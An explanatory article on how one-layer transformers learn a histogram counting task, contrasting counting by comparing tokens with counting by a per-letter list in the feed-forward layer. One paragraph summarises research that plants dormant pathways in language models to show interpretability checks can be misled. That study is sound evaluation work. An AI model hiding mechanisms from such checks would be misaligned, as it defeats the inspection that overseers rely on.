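# Memorisation and algorithms in small transformers: how a model solves a task without the intended mechanism

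## Small transformers and two ways to solve a task

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes an output from it. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and today's large language models use it. Those models have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and it is hard to work out from them how a model reaches an answer. So researchers also train very small transformers, often with one layer and a few thousand parameters, on tasks such as counting letters or adding hours on a clock. At that size, researchers can sometimes work out exactly what the trained weights compute.

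Small transformers often compute something other than what the experimenters intended. A network can get every answer right by working it out, or by storing the answers, or something close to them, in its weights. On familiar inputs, the network's outputs don't show which method it is using.

### A one-layer transformer

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) used close to the simplest possible transformer in *Counting in Small Transformers*. Its input is a sequence of L tokens. Each token is one symbol, here a letter, from an alphabet of T possible tokens.

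The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector of d numbers, called the token's embedding. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with every other weight, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

Next comes attention, which mixes the positions. For each pair of positions the model computes a score: it multiplies one embedding by a learned matrix, the other embedding by a second learned matrix, takes the dot product of the two results (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and divides by the square root of d. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likens the first vector to a request and the second to an address, so that the score measures how well the address fits the request. A function called softmax then turns the scores of one position into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the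 weights are always positive and always sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output of attention at that position is the average of all the embeddings under these weights. (Larger transformers apply one more matrix to the embeddings before averaging; Behrens and colleagues left it out.)

The residual connection adds the position's own embedding to this average. Without this connection, information about the position's original token could be lost.

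Last, the feed-forward layer applies the same weights to each position separately. Each of its p hidden neurons multiplies the vector's d numbers by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In effect, a neuron measures how far the vector points in one direction, so p neurons can measure it along p directions. A final set of weights turns their outputs into one score per possible answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

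```
token
  → embedding: look up its d numbers
  → attention: average the embeddings of all positions, by weight
  → residual connection: add the position's own embedding back in
  → feed-forward layer: p neurons, then one score per possible answer
  → answer: the highest score
```

When T, d and p are all 32 and there are ten possible answers, the whole model has about 4,500 parameters. This total is the model size, which is distinct from d and p. Only attention moves information between positions, so the model needs it for any task where the answer at one position depends on the input at others.

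### The histogram task

One such task is the histogram task, a counting problem that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) used as one of their test problems in *Thinking Like Transformers*. For each position, the model has to output how often the token there occurs in the whole sequence. For [A, B, D, D, B, B] the right output is [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3], because A occurs once, B three times and D twice. The order of the tokens doesn't affect the counts, so Behrens and colleagues gave their model no information about positions.

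Suppose the alphabet is A, B, C, D and each token's embedding has a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so that B is (0, 1, 0, 0). In a sequence with one A, three Bs and two Ds, attention that weights all six positions equally gives the average (1/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6) at every position. The residual connection then adds 1 to the entry for the position's own token, which at a B gives (1/6, 9/6, 0, 2/6). The feed-forward layer still has to extract the count, which is in the second entry at a B but the fourth at a D. It can do this with one neuron for each token of the alphabet (inventory-based counting). Alternatively, attention can compare the tokens pair by pair, so that the count ends up in one direction that a single neuron can read (relation-based counting).

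Both get the task right. Only the first needs a list of the alphabet in the feed-forward layer.

### Two things called memorising

A stored solution keeps each item separately in the weights, so the space it needs grows with the number of items. An algorithmic solution applies the same few operations to every input, whether or not that input occurred in training. The term "memorising" is ambiguous because it can mean storing either of two different kinds of item.

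Example memorisation means storing individual training inputs with their answers, which doesn't help the model with new inputs. Storing the alphabet means keeping an entry for each token, and these entries still apply to new inputs because every new sequence is made of the same tokens. Behrens and colleagues mean storing the alphabet when they write about memorisation in the feed-forward layer or call the layer a look-up table.

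The main experiments used sequences of 10 tokens (L) drawn from a vocabulary of 32 (T), which allows 32^10, or about 10^15, possible sequences. The model trained for 500 rounds on 10,000 freshly generated sequences each, so it saw at most five million, and its accuracy was measured on 3,000 further ones. Under those conditions, a model could not reach perfect accuracy with a table of past sequences, but it can with a table of the 32 tokens. Inventory-based counting therefore combines a general procedure with a stored list, and calling it "just memorisation" would be misleading.

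Example memorisation is easier to see in modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by the modulus M. Here is the whole table for M = 4, with four of the sixteen pairs kept out of training:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 1 | ? |

A lookup table with twelve entries and the rule "add, then take the remainder after dividing by 4" agree on all twelve training pairs, so testing on those pairs can't distinguish them. On the other four pairs, the rule gives 3 for 1 + 2, 1 for 2 + 3, 0 for 3 + 1 and 2 for 3 + 3. The lookup table has no entries for these pairs, but a network always outputs something. If it outputs 0 whenever it has nothing stored, it gets only 3 + 1 right, which is chance level.

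An intermediate solution is a table that ignores the order of the two numbers. It can answer 1 + 2 from its entry for 2 + 1, and can answer 2 + 3 and 3 + 1 in the same way. It therefore gets three of the four unseen pairs right without adding. Only 3 + 3 distinguishes it from a model that adds, because swapping the numbers gives the same unseen pair.

### The intended mechanism

An intended mechanism is the way a designer expects the model to solve the task. The model may learn a different way, because training rewards correct answers regardless of how the weights produce them.

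Weiss and colleagues came close to writing down such expectations with RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention and feed-forward layers can do. A RASP program for a task also gives the number of layers and attention heads (copies of the attention step that run side by side) that should suffice. They wrote programs for eight tasks, trained transformers of the prescribed sizes, and compared the trained models' attention patterns with those of the programs. On seven of the eight tasks, the best model got more than 99.5% of the answers right. The patterns clearly matched on one, the histogram task with an extra token at the start of each input. For reversing a sequence, the match was partial. The program finds the sequence's length by attending evenly to all positions, while the trained model's first layer gave more attention to the last position and had,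 they wrote, "learned a different solution from our own".

For three of the tasks, suitable weights for the intended solution existed, but ordinary training had found different ones. When Weiss and colleagues added a training penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, the models scored above 99% with patterns close to the program's. Zhao makes the general point that proving a transformer can represent a function does not guarantee that training will find the weights for it.

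How far a model departs from the intended mechanism also depends on how detailed the expectation was. Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks trained on the same modular addition task can learn either of two algorithms, switching sharply between them as network width and attention strength vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure that differ only in low-level details. Someone who expected that abstract procedure would count both kinds of network as using the intended mechanism.

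### Four tests

The oldest test is to try inputs that were not in the training set. If a model with perfect training accuracy fails on them, that is good evidence that it has memorised examples. The memorisation may be temporary, because on some tasks test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become perfect, a delay known as grokking. If the model succeeds, it is not using a plain table of examples, but it could still be using the order-blind table above unless the test includes pairs like 3 + 3. The test cannot distinguish the two ways of counting, since both handle new sequences.

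Training on random labels gives a baseline for memorisation, because the network has nothing to learn except the examples themselves. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, randomised the labels of a set of small photographs in ten classes. An image network reached 100% on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and no other change, it reached 100% and 85.75%. The experiment shows that a network can store its whole training set, but not that it does so when the labels make sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets the experiment in this limited way, as evidence that such networks are not restricted to simple functions and yet generalise well on natural data.

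A newer variant puts the random part and the real part into the same training run. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) appended four random bits to every target in a task that otherwise follows a rule. A model can only memorise these bits, so its accuracy on them tracks how well it has memorised individual examples during training, and this can be compared with its accuracy on the rest of the target. In these runs, accuracy on new inputs began to rise while the model was still memorising the bits, so a model can learn a rule and store examples at the same time. The paper treats the bits only as a reference. They may be easier or harder to memorise than whatever the rule does not yet cover, so subtracting one accuracy from the other does not show how much of the model's performance comes from the rule.

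Another approach is to isolate one component and feed it artificial inputs. Behrens and colleagues mixed three token embeddings in varying proportions, added one of the three again to stand in for the residual connection, and recorded which count the feed-forward layer produced. In models that count by inventory, the output followed the share of the token in the residual connection and hardly reacted to the other two. This shows what the component can do with such inputs, which is much more than overall accuracy shows.

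An artificial input may activate a mechanism that real inputs never do. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, then altered the models' internal states. They trained a widely used search method with the pathways in place, on a task about choosing "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted part. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, their check flagged at most 0.8% of successes, so the danger may be small in practice. However, the check misses some kinds of pathway, and one larger model did produce suspicious cases. The counting mixtures look fairly safe, since their proportions sum to one, as softmax weights do.

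Even when one explanation of a network's mechanism passes a test perfectly, a rival explanation may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms, and each fitted the network perfectly in several places.

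A final test is to shrink the model until it fails. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, did this for random facts, which a model can only memorise. They started at d = 32 and halved it until training failed, then used binary search to find the smallest d that worked. A run succeeded if the model got every fact right for 50 steps in a row within 40,000 steps. Success at a given size can rule out mechanisms that need a larger model. For example, a model with p = 1 that counts correctly over 32 tokens cannot be using a separate neuron for each token. Failure is weaker evidence, because the run might have succeeded with better settings or longer training. Basareh and colleagues attribute earlier, lower estimates of what transformers can store to this problem. The test also doesn't show which mechanism a larger model uses. When p is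 at least T and attention can also compare tokens, the model has room for both ways of counting, and Behrens and colleagues could not tell from the trained weights whether their models used one of them or a blend.

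## Counting by comparing tokens

Very small models are the best place to look for relation-based counting, because a feed-forward layer with one hidden neuron cannot store a list of the alphabet.

### Six variants of one model

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained six variants of the one-layer model on the histogram task. The variants differ in how they weight the embeddings when adding them up. The work appears in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, an early version of the paper they published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

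In four variants, the weights depend on the tokens through the dot-product scores of ordinary attention. The other two use fixed mixing, where a learned L × L table of weights is the same for every input, so position 3 gives position 7 the same weight whether or not they hold the same letter.

Both kinds of mixing come with and without softmax. Without softmax, the raw scores are the weights. They need not sum to one, so the result is a weighted sum rather than an average. Two of the dot-product variants also put a beginning-of-sequence token, written # here, before every input. This token is always the same, and the model doesn't have to count it.

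| Mixing | Extra token | Softmax | Is one hidden neuron enough when d ≥ T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | yes | no | yes |
| Dot product | yes | yes | yes |
| Dot product | no | no | yes |
| Dot product | no | yes | no |
| Fixed | no | no | no |
| Fixed | no | yes | no |

Behrens and colleagues ran their main experiments with T = 32 and L = 10, using 14 values of d and 14 values of p, each from 1 to 128. They trained every combination five times, for 980 runs per variant. They recorded the average accuracy and marked the combinations where at least one run got every test answer right. A second set of experiments with T = 64 and L = 15 showed the same pattern.

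Behrens and colleagues generated each sequence by first splitting its ten positions into groups, such as 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, and then assigning a letter to each group. This made higher counts common enough for accuracy to be a useful measure of counting ability. If the letters had been drawn independently and evenly from an alphabet of 32, about 75% of positions would have held a letter that occurs only once, so a model that always outputs 1 would have scored about 75%.

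### With an extra token and no softmax

The simplest version of relation-based counting uses the extra token and leaves out softmax. Behrens and colleagues chose weights for this version by hand to prove that such a model can solve the task.

The construction needs orthogonal embeddings of length 1, so that the dot product of any two different letters is 0 and the dot product of a letter with itself is 1. This requires d to be at least T. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings overlap and the comparisons become noisy. For the alphabet A, B, C, D, the embeddings can be (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The extra token's embedding is their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1), so its dot product with every letter is 1.

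The learned matrices only have to cancel the division by the square root of d, so that the attention weights are the plain dot products. At any position, the weights are then 1 for the extra token, 1 for every copy of the same letter (including the position itself) and 0 for every other letter. Here is the calculation at a B in [#, A, B, D, D, B, B]:

```
weights:               # 1   A 0   B 1   D 0   D 0   B 1   B 1
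attention:             (1,1,1,1) + 3 × (0,1,0,0)  =  (1,4,1,1)
residual connection:   (1,4,1,1) + (0,1,0,0)      =  (1,5,1,1)
hidden neuron:         1 + 5 + 1 + 1 − 5          =  3
```

The neuron adds the four numbers, which is the same as taking the dot product with the extra token's embedding, and subtracts 5. At a D the vector is (1, 1, 1, 4), which gives 7 − 5 = 2. At the A it is (3, 1, 1, 1), which gives 6 − 5 = 1. The same neuron works for every letter because the sum doesn't depend on which entry the copies went into.

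In general the sum before subtracting is T + 1 + count. The extra token contributes T, the residual connection contributes 1, and each copy of the letter contributes 1. The constant to subtract is therefore T + 1. (The paper's appendix subtracts T, which leaves every result one too high.)

The model still has to turn this number into a choice between possible answers. The last set of weights can do so by giving each answer c the score 2 × c × r − c², where r is the neuron's output. If r is 3, the answers 1 to 5 get scores of 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so the model chooses 3. The score equals r² − (r − c)², so it is highest for the c closest to r. Each score is a multiple of r plus a constant, so one neuron is enough however many answers there are.

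### Without the extra token

In the calculation above, the extra token adds the same amount at every position, so it carries no information about the count. A model without softmax doesn't need the extra token.

For this case, Behrens and colleagues add the same vector to every letter's embedding. In the example, that vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), so A becomes (2, 1, 1, 1) and B becomes (1, 2, 1, 1). The dot product of B with itself is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the dot product of B with A is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. For an alphabet of T letters, the two values are T + 3 and T + 2.

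The hidden neuron measures how much of the shared direction the final vector contains. It multiplies each of the four numbers by 1/5, so that any single letter's embedding gives exactly 1. A weighted sum of embeddings then gives the sum of the weights. At a B in [A, B, D, D, B, B] there are three matching positions with weight 7 and three others with weight 6, and the residual connection adds one more embedding:

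```
residual connection:     1
three matching tokens:   3 × 7 = 21
three other tokens:      3 × 6 = 18
total:                   40
subtract 37:             3
```

The constant 37 is the total the neuron would measure if no position matched, made up of 1 for the residual connection and 6 × 6 for the six positions. Each matching position adds exactly 1. The total is 39 at a D and 38 at the A, so subtracting 37 gives 2 and 1.

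The plain embeddings would also have worked here. At a B they give (0, 4, 0, 0), whose entries sum to the count plus one. With a shared direction, the count can still be recovered when tokens that don't match also get large weights, because only the difference between 7 and 6 matters. This tolerance is useful because nothing in training requires the weights to be exactly 0 and 1. However, the constant depends on the sequence length (in general it is 1 + L(T + 2)), so the same weights would miscount a longer sequence. The experiments all used the same length.

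### With softmax

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1 for every input, so without an extra token their sum can't be used as a count. With the extra token, the model can still count by comparing tokens, but the information about the count is in the share of attention that goes to the extra token.

Suppose the scores are the same as before, 1 for the extra token and for matching letters and 0 for the others. Softmax turns a score of 1 into e (about 2.72) and a score of 0 into 1, and then divides by the total. For a letter that occurs k times, the extra token's weight is

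```
e / ((k + 1) × e + L − k)
```

Each additional copy of the letter replaces a 1 in the total with 2.72. The total grows, so the extra token's share shrinks. The neuron again takes the dot product with the extra token's embedding, which is T for the extra token and 1 for every letter. If the extra token's weight is w, the result is 2 + (T − 1) × w, including the residual connection. With L = 10 and T = 32, this gives:

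| Count | Weight on the extra token | Neuron's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 7.84 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 6.71 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 5.95 |
| 9 | 0.096 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 4.82 |

The measurement falls in smaller and smaller steps as the count rises. The last set of weights can still use the same scoring rule, with 7.84 in place of 1, 7.22 in place of 2 and so on, and one neuron is still enough. Behrens (2025), in *Phase transitions between mechanisms in small models of transformers*, states the general result that for any L of at least 2, weights exist with which this variant gets every histogram right, provided that d ≥ T > 2 and p = 1.

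The shrinking steps do matter for longer sequences. In this construction, the weights for counts of 9 and 10 differ by 0.0055 when L is 10, but those for counts of 99 and 100 differ by only 0.00006 when L is 100. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in a related task, counting the spaces in a text with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Without softmax, the model can count exactly with weights that don't have to grow with the length, because every space adds the same vector. With softmax, no finite weights let it output the exact count as a single number. It can get close enough for rounding to give the right answer, but only with weights that grow with the length.

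A model that gives each possible count its own score, as in the histogram experiments, avoids this. It only has to distinguish neighbouring counts, and softmax pushes them closer together without changing their order. Shaffy and colleagues proved that the weights can then stay bounded at any length, but the margins by which the right answer outscores the others still shrink. In their trained models, which also had a normalisation step after attention, the smallest margin fell from about 10^-3 at a maximum length of 100 to about 10^-6 at 1,000, and at the longer length only one of three runs got every input right. The proof that a solution exists for any L is therefore little evidence that a real model, which stores its numbers with limited precision, would count long sequences reliably, though this hardly matters at L = 10.

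### What training finds

Accuracy gives a first indication of whether training finds anything like the hand-written weights. When d was larger than T, both variants with the extra token reached 100% accuracy or close to it. The dot-product variant with neither softmax nor the extra token did about as well, even with a single hidden neuron. With softmax but without the extra token, the model came close to 100% only when p was also about as large as the alphabet.

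The variants that can count by comparison also reached high accuracy with fewer parameters. When d and T are both 32, reducing p from 32 to 1 shrinks the feed-forward layer from 1,386 parameters to 53. Most of the remaining parameters are in the two attention matrices (2,048) and the embedding table (1,024). The embedding table still needs a row for every letter, because attention can only tell letters apart if their embeddings differ. Relation-based counting only avoids storing the alphabet again in the feed-forward layer.

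Behrens and colleagues examined their best model with p = 2, which had d = 45, softmax and the extra token, and got 99.9% of the answers right. The overlaps between its embeddings fell into three separate groups: pairs of the same letter, pairs of different letters, and pairs of a letter with the extra token. The weight on the extra token differed between letters with different counts, as the construction requires.

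They then fed the feed-forward layer artificial mixtures, as they did with the models that count by inventory. They mixed the embeddings of the extra token and one letter, D, in varying proportions, then added the embedding of another letter, B, to represent the residual connection. As the extra token's share changed, the output moved from one count to another. At the shares that attention had produced in a real sequence, the output was always the right count, whichever letters they used. This is strong evidence that the layer responds almost only to the extra token's share. However, the mixtures were simpler than real ones, which can include up to ten different letters.

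The trained model gave less attention to matching letters than to different ones, the opposite of the construction. If matching letters score 0 and everything else scores 1, each additional copy makes the total smaller, so with L = 10 the extra token's weight rises from 0.10 at a count of 1 to 0.13 at a count of 5. This works just as well, because the last set of weights can convert a rising value into a count as easily as a falling one.

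Behrens and colleagues describe the match between trained and constructed models as close "up to symmetries". Many different sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, rotating all the embeddings together and adjusting the matrices that use them changes almost every number in the model but none of its answers. Comparing overlaps, attention weights and responses to test inputs is therefore more informative than comparing raw weights. On those measures, the trained model counts by comparison, though the details differ from those of the constructed model. The trained model was the best of many runs, so the result shows that training can find this mechanism but not how often it does.

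### What RASP predicted

The extra token was already part of the solution that Weiss and colleagues wrote in RASP, their programming language for transformer computations. In RASP, attention selects some positions and averages a value over them. An average doesn't directly give a count, since three ones and five ones have the same average. The program therefore puts a 1 at the extra token and a 0 everywhere else. At a B in [#, A, B, D, D, B, B], it selects the extra token and the three Bs. The average is 1/4, so the program inverts it to get 4, then subtracts 1 for the extra token to get 3.

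This is an idealised form of the softmax mechanism. RASP gives unselected positions a weight of exactly zero, so the extra token's weight is 1 / (k + 1). A trained model can approach this by scaling up its scores, which also widens the gaps between counts.

Without an extra token, the program has to use the first letter of the sequence as its reference, and it needs a second attention head to check whether that letter matches the one it is counting. Weiss and colleagues therefore concluded that "without such neutral positions, counting requires an additional head". In their experiments without the extra token, models with two heads averaged 99.9% and models with one head averaged 91.9%. This seems to support their conclusion, but the one-head figure is an average over a few training runs on sequences of up to 100 tokens, and a failure to learn in that setting doesn't prove that one head cannot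 do it.

The dot-product variant without softmax is a clear exception, since it counts by comparison with one layer, one head and no extra token. It succeeds by adding up the weighted embeddings without dividing by anything, which RASP can't do because its attention always averages, as softmax attention does. So the exception reflects a limit of RASP as a description of all attention-like models more than an error in the program. The extra token appears necessary for counting by comparison with a single softmax head, and Behrens and colleagues' results support Weiss and colleagues on this point. But the prediction is too broad, because comparison isn't the only way to count.

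Ordinary language models use softmax, so the version to look for in them is the one with a reference token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports it in GPT-2 small, which is far larger than any model in these experiments. Some of its attention heads, including some in the first layer, respond to how often something occurs in the text and use the beginning-of-sequence token as the reference.

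## Counting with one neuron for each token

Three of the six variants reach near-perfect accuracy only when they have about as many hidden neurons as there are letters. Two use fixed mixing, and the third is ordinary softmax attention without an extra token. None of the three can represent the count along a single direction, so the feed-forward layer has to read it separately for each letter.

### Why one neuron is not enough

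Relation-based counting works because matching letters get a different weight from the others, so the total amount of a shared direction depends on the count, and one neuron can detect that total. With fixed mixing, the weights don't depend on the letters, so the total is the same whatever the count.

Softmax attention does compare the letters. However, as Behrens and colleagues point out, each position's weights always sum to 1, which makes the total the same for every input. Suppose that matching letters score 1, other letters score 0, and every embedding contains exactly 1 of the shared direction. For [A, B, D, D, B, B], attention then gives these amounts:

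| Position | From matching letters | From other letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| a D | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 |
| the A | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |

The residual connection adds another 1, so the neuron measures 2 everywhere. An extra token avoids this because its embedding can contain more of the shared direction than a letter's does, and the token's weight depends on the count.

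Giving the letters different amounts of the direction doesn't help. Suppose a softmax model with one neuron is right about every sequence of ten identical letters. For each of these sequences, the neuron measures twice the amount in the letter's embedding (once from attention and once from the residual connection), and the model must answer 10. The last set of weights gives each answer a single unbroken range of measurements, so everything between the smallest and largest of these measurements also leads to 10. In a mixed sequence, the neuron measures the amount in the position's own letter plus a weighted average of the amounts in all ten positions. This sum always falls within that range, so the model would answer 10 for every sequence.

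*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) had already described the effect of softmax on a similar task, counting cells of the same colour in a small grid. Without softmax, attention can give each matching cell a weight of 1, so three matching cells add up to 3. With softmax, each gets 1/3, so they add up to 1. The paper suggests that this is why its standard transformer failed. That may be right for its model, but the argument rules out only one way of counting, because softmax attention still preserves proportions.

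Proportions do not always determine counts. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) uses the sequences 10 and 1100 in a proof about transformers without positional information. Half the digits in each sequence are ones, so averaging gives the same result for both, although the counts differ. The histogram experiments do not have this problem because every sequence has ten positions, so a letter that makes up 3/10 of a sequence must occur three times.

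### Reading one letter's share

With orthogonal embeddings, each letter's share stays in that letter's own direction, so in [A, B, D, D, B, B] the feed-forward layer has to read the second entry at a B and the fourth at a D.

Behrens and colleagues wrote down weights that do this. Every position gives every position a weight of 1/L. The feed-forward layer has one neuron per letter, whose weights are that letter's embedding, so the neuron measures how much of the letter the vector contains. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and, like all neurons in this layer, outputs zero if the result is negative. At a B, the calculation is:

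```
neuron for:               A       B       C       D
average:                 1/6     3/6      0      2/6
residual connection:     1/6     9/6      0      2/6
subtract 1:             −5/6     3/6     −1     −4/6
output:                   0      0.5      0       0
```

At a B, only the neuron for B is active. The residual connection has added 1 to the entry for B, and subtracting 1 leaves B's share, 3/6. The neuron for D has a share of only 2/6, so subtracting 1 takes it below zero. At every position, the neurons for all the other letters stay inactive for the same reason, since no share can be larger than 1. At a D, only the neuron for D is active, with an output of 2/6, and at the A, only the neuron for A is active, with an output of 1/6. Multiplying these outputs by the sequence length gives the counts 3, 2 and 1.

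The residual connection therefore selects which letter to count, and the subtraction removes the rest. Without the residual connection, the vector would be the same at every position, so the model couldn't give different answers for A, B and D.

The last set of weights can treat all the neurons alike, so only the first half of the feed-forward layer has to distinguish the letters. Each answer c gets the score 2 × c × L × r − c², where r is the sum of all the neurons' outputs. This is the scoring rule from relation-based counting, with L × r as the count.

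Fixed mixing with softmax can use the same solution, because ten equal scores become ten weights of 1/10. So can ordinary attention: if its learned matrices contain only zeros, all scores are zero and the weights are again equal. It can also go on comparing letters. With scores of 1 for matching letters and 0 for the others, the neuron for a letter that occurs k times outputs

```
k × e / (k × e + L − k)
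```

and the other neurons still output zero. For L = 10, the two kinds of mixing give:

| Count | Output with equal weights | Output with softmax comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparison moves the low counts further apart and the high counts closer together. The output is no longer proportional to the count, but the scoring rule can again use the actual values (0.23 for a count of 1, 0.40 for 2, and so on).

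### What trained models do

These constructions show that T neurons are enough when d is also at least T. The evidence that a model needs about that many comes mostly from training experiments. For fixed mixing, Behrens and colleagues found that the sizes at which the construction works roughly matched the sizes at which nearly all trained models succeeded. One neuron is provably too few for the softmax variants, but a poor result with 20 neurons, for example, could be a failure of training.

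They also looked inside individual models. One with fixed mixing and softmax, trained on 64 letters with d and p both at 128, got 99.97% of the answers right. Its learned table gave each position a weight of about 0.08 for itself and 0.11 for every other position, where the construction has 0.10 throughout. The difference is harmless because a position always matches itself, so its own weight adds the same amount whatever the count. A letter that occurs once gets a share of 0.08, each further copy adds 0.11, and the last set of weights can correct for the different starting point.

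A second model, which used softmax attention without an extra token and had T, d and p all set to 32, reached 99.47%. Its attention weights were higher for matching letters than for different ones. This comparison changes the size of each letter's share, but the feed-forward layer still has to find the right share. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern might miss this step and wrongly conclude that the count comes from comparing tokens alone.

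The tests with artificial mixtures of three letters support this, since the answer in both models followed the letter in the residual connection. A layer that measured only one shared direction could not produce this result, because it could not distinguish that letter from the other two. In the model with ordinary attention, the boundaries between neighbouring answers were unevenly spaced, which fits the uneven steps in the table above.

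Trained models don't always use exactly one neuron per letter. In the construction, a single neuron is active at each position, so the score of each answer is a straight-line function of that neuron's output. With fixed mixing, that output is proportional to the count, so plotting the scores against the count should give straight lines. When Behrens and colleagues plotted the scores of their best models with fixed mixing and softmax, some of the lines were bent. A bend means that neurons switch on or off as the count rises, so several neurons must help count one letter. "One neuron for each token" therefore describes the construction and the approximate width a model needs, but it doesn't reliably describe how a trained layer counts.

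### An algorithm or a stored list?

Training covers far too few of the possible sequences for a table of examples to work. Even a table that ignored order would fail, because there are about 1.1 billion combinations of letters and the training sequences cover less than half a percent of them.

Even so, Behrens and colleagues use the language of memory throughout. *Counting on Algorithmic Capacity*, an earlier workshop paper by Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborova, calls the whole feed-forward block a "memorization module" that must be large enough for the kind of mixing that comes before it.

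In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) describe nearly the same construction, which they call the Histogram solution. They present it as an efficient algorithm and don't describe its neurons as a memory of the alphabet. In their task, the model counts how many times a sequence contains its last token, and only that token. Each token gets its own direction, attention weights all positions equally, and the residual connection preserves the last token so that the feed-forward layer can pick out the matching entry. They prove that one layer, one attention head and d hidden neurons are enough if d is at least as large as the alphabet.

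The two groups disagree partly because they compare the solution with different alternatives. Behrens and colleagues compare it with relation-based counting, which uses a single neuron, so 32 neurons seem like a lot. Yehudai and colleagues' alternative also compares tokens, but they want the count as a number rather than as a choice among listed answers. Softmax gives them one divided by the count, and converting this to the count requires a feed-forward layer that gets wider as sequences get longer. The Histogram solution's width doesn't grow with sequence length, so it is the smaller of the two in that setting.

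Both "algorithm" and "memorisation" describe the procedure accurately, because it generalises over sequences but not over letters. "Algorithm" emphasises the steps, which are the same for every sequence, and "memorisation" emphasises the list of letters, which grows with the alphabet.

### Adding a letter

Adding a letter, E, to a model that already counts A to D by inventory shows the limits of the list. Suppose E gets a new embedding in a direction that no other letter uses. This requires a spare dimension, as does the alternative below. In [E, B, D, D, B, B], the model still counts the Bs and Ds correctly, because E has replaced A and the other shares are unchanged. At the E itself, no neuron is active, so every answer c scores −c² and the model answers 1 however many Es there are.

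To count E, the model needs another neuron. The neuron's incoming weights have to match E's embedding, and its outgoing weights can be copies of any other neuron's. With 32 dimensions and ten possible answers, the neuron adds 43 parameters, on top of the 32 in E's row of the embedding table.

Relation-based counting can avoid the extra neuron, though not with the particular weights in the earlier examples. There, the shared direction was the sum of all the letters' own directions, so a new letter would change both the direction and the constant. A small change fixes this. Let each letter have a 1 in its own place and another 1 in a place that all letters share. Without softmax, matching letters then get a weight of 2 and other letters a weight of 1. In the shared place, a B in [E, B, D, D, B, B] ends up with:

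```
residual connection:     1
three matching tokens:   3 × 2 = 6
three other tokens:      3 × 1 = 3
total:                   10
subtract 7:              3
```

At the E, the total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, which gives 1. The constant is L + 1 and doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet. A new letter needs only an embedding that follows the pattern, so the attention matrices and the neuron can stay as they are.

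A trained model may still be unable to count a letter it has never seen. Training sets the embeddings, so the row for an unseen letter keeps its random starting values, which won't follow the pattern. Yehudai and colleagues trained larger transformers on 32 tokens and tested them on 64. The models failed on the new tokens with ordinary learned embeddings, but did much better when each token had a fixed random vector or when the input was a plain number that the model could place on a scale.

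Training cannot have given the feed-forward layer an entry for each unseen token, so the result with random vectors needs another explanation. Some kind of comparison is the natural one, but Yehudai and colleagues did not examine the mechanism. They report that the absolute error stayed flat as the alphabet grew, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a larger alphabet with the same sequence length lowers the average count. They warn elsewhere in the paper that smaller counts make absolute errors look better than they are. The models may have generalised to new tokens without counting them exactly.

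Behrens and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with arbitrary objects in place of a fixed alphabet. None of the one-layer variants they studied learned to count perfectly, and they suspect that the task needs at least two layers. Relation-based counting makes it easy to add a new letter, but it doesn't by itself produce a suitable embedding for that letter.

### What each strategy costs

Counting neurons makes inventory-based counting look expensive, but counting parameters gives a different picture. The following totals are for 32 letters, 32 dimensions, sequences of ten and ten possible answers, with the embeddings included:

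| Part of the model | Fixed mixing, p = 32 | Dot product, p = 1 | Dot product with softmax, p = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Mixing | 100 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Feed-forward layer | 1,386 | 53 | 1,386 |
| Total | 2,510 | 3,125 | 4,458 |

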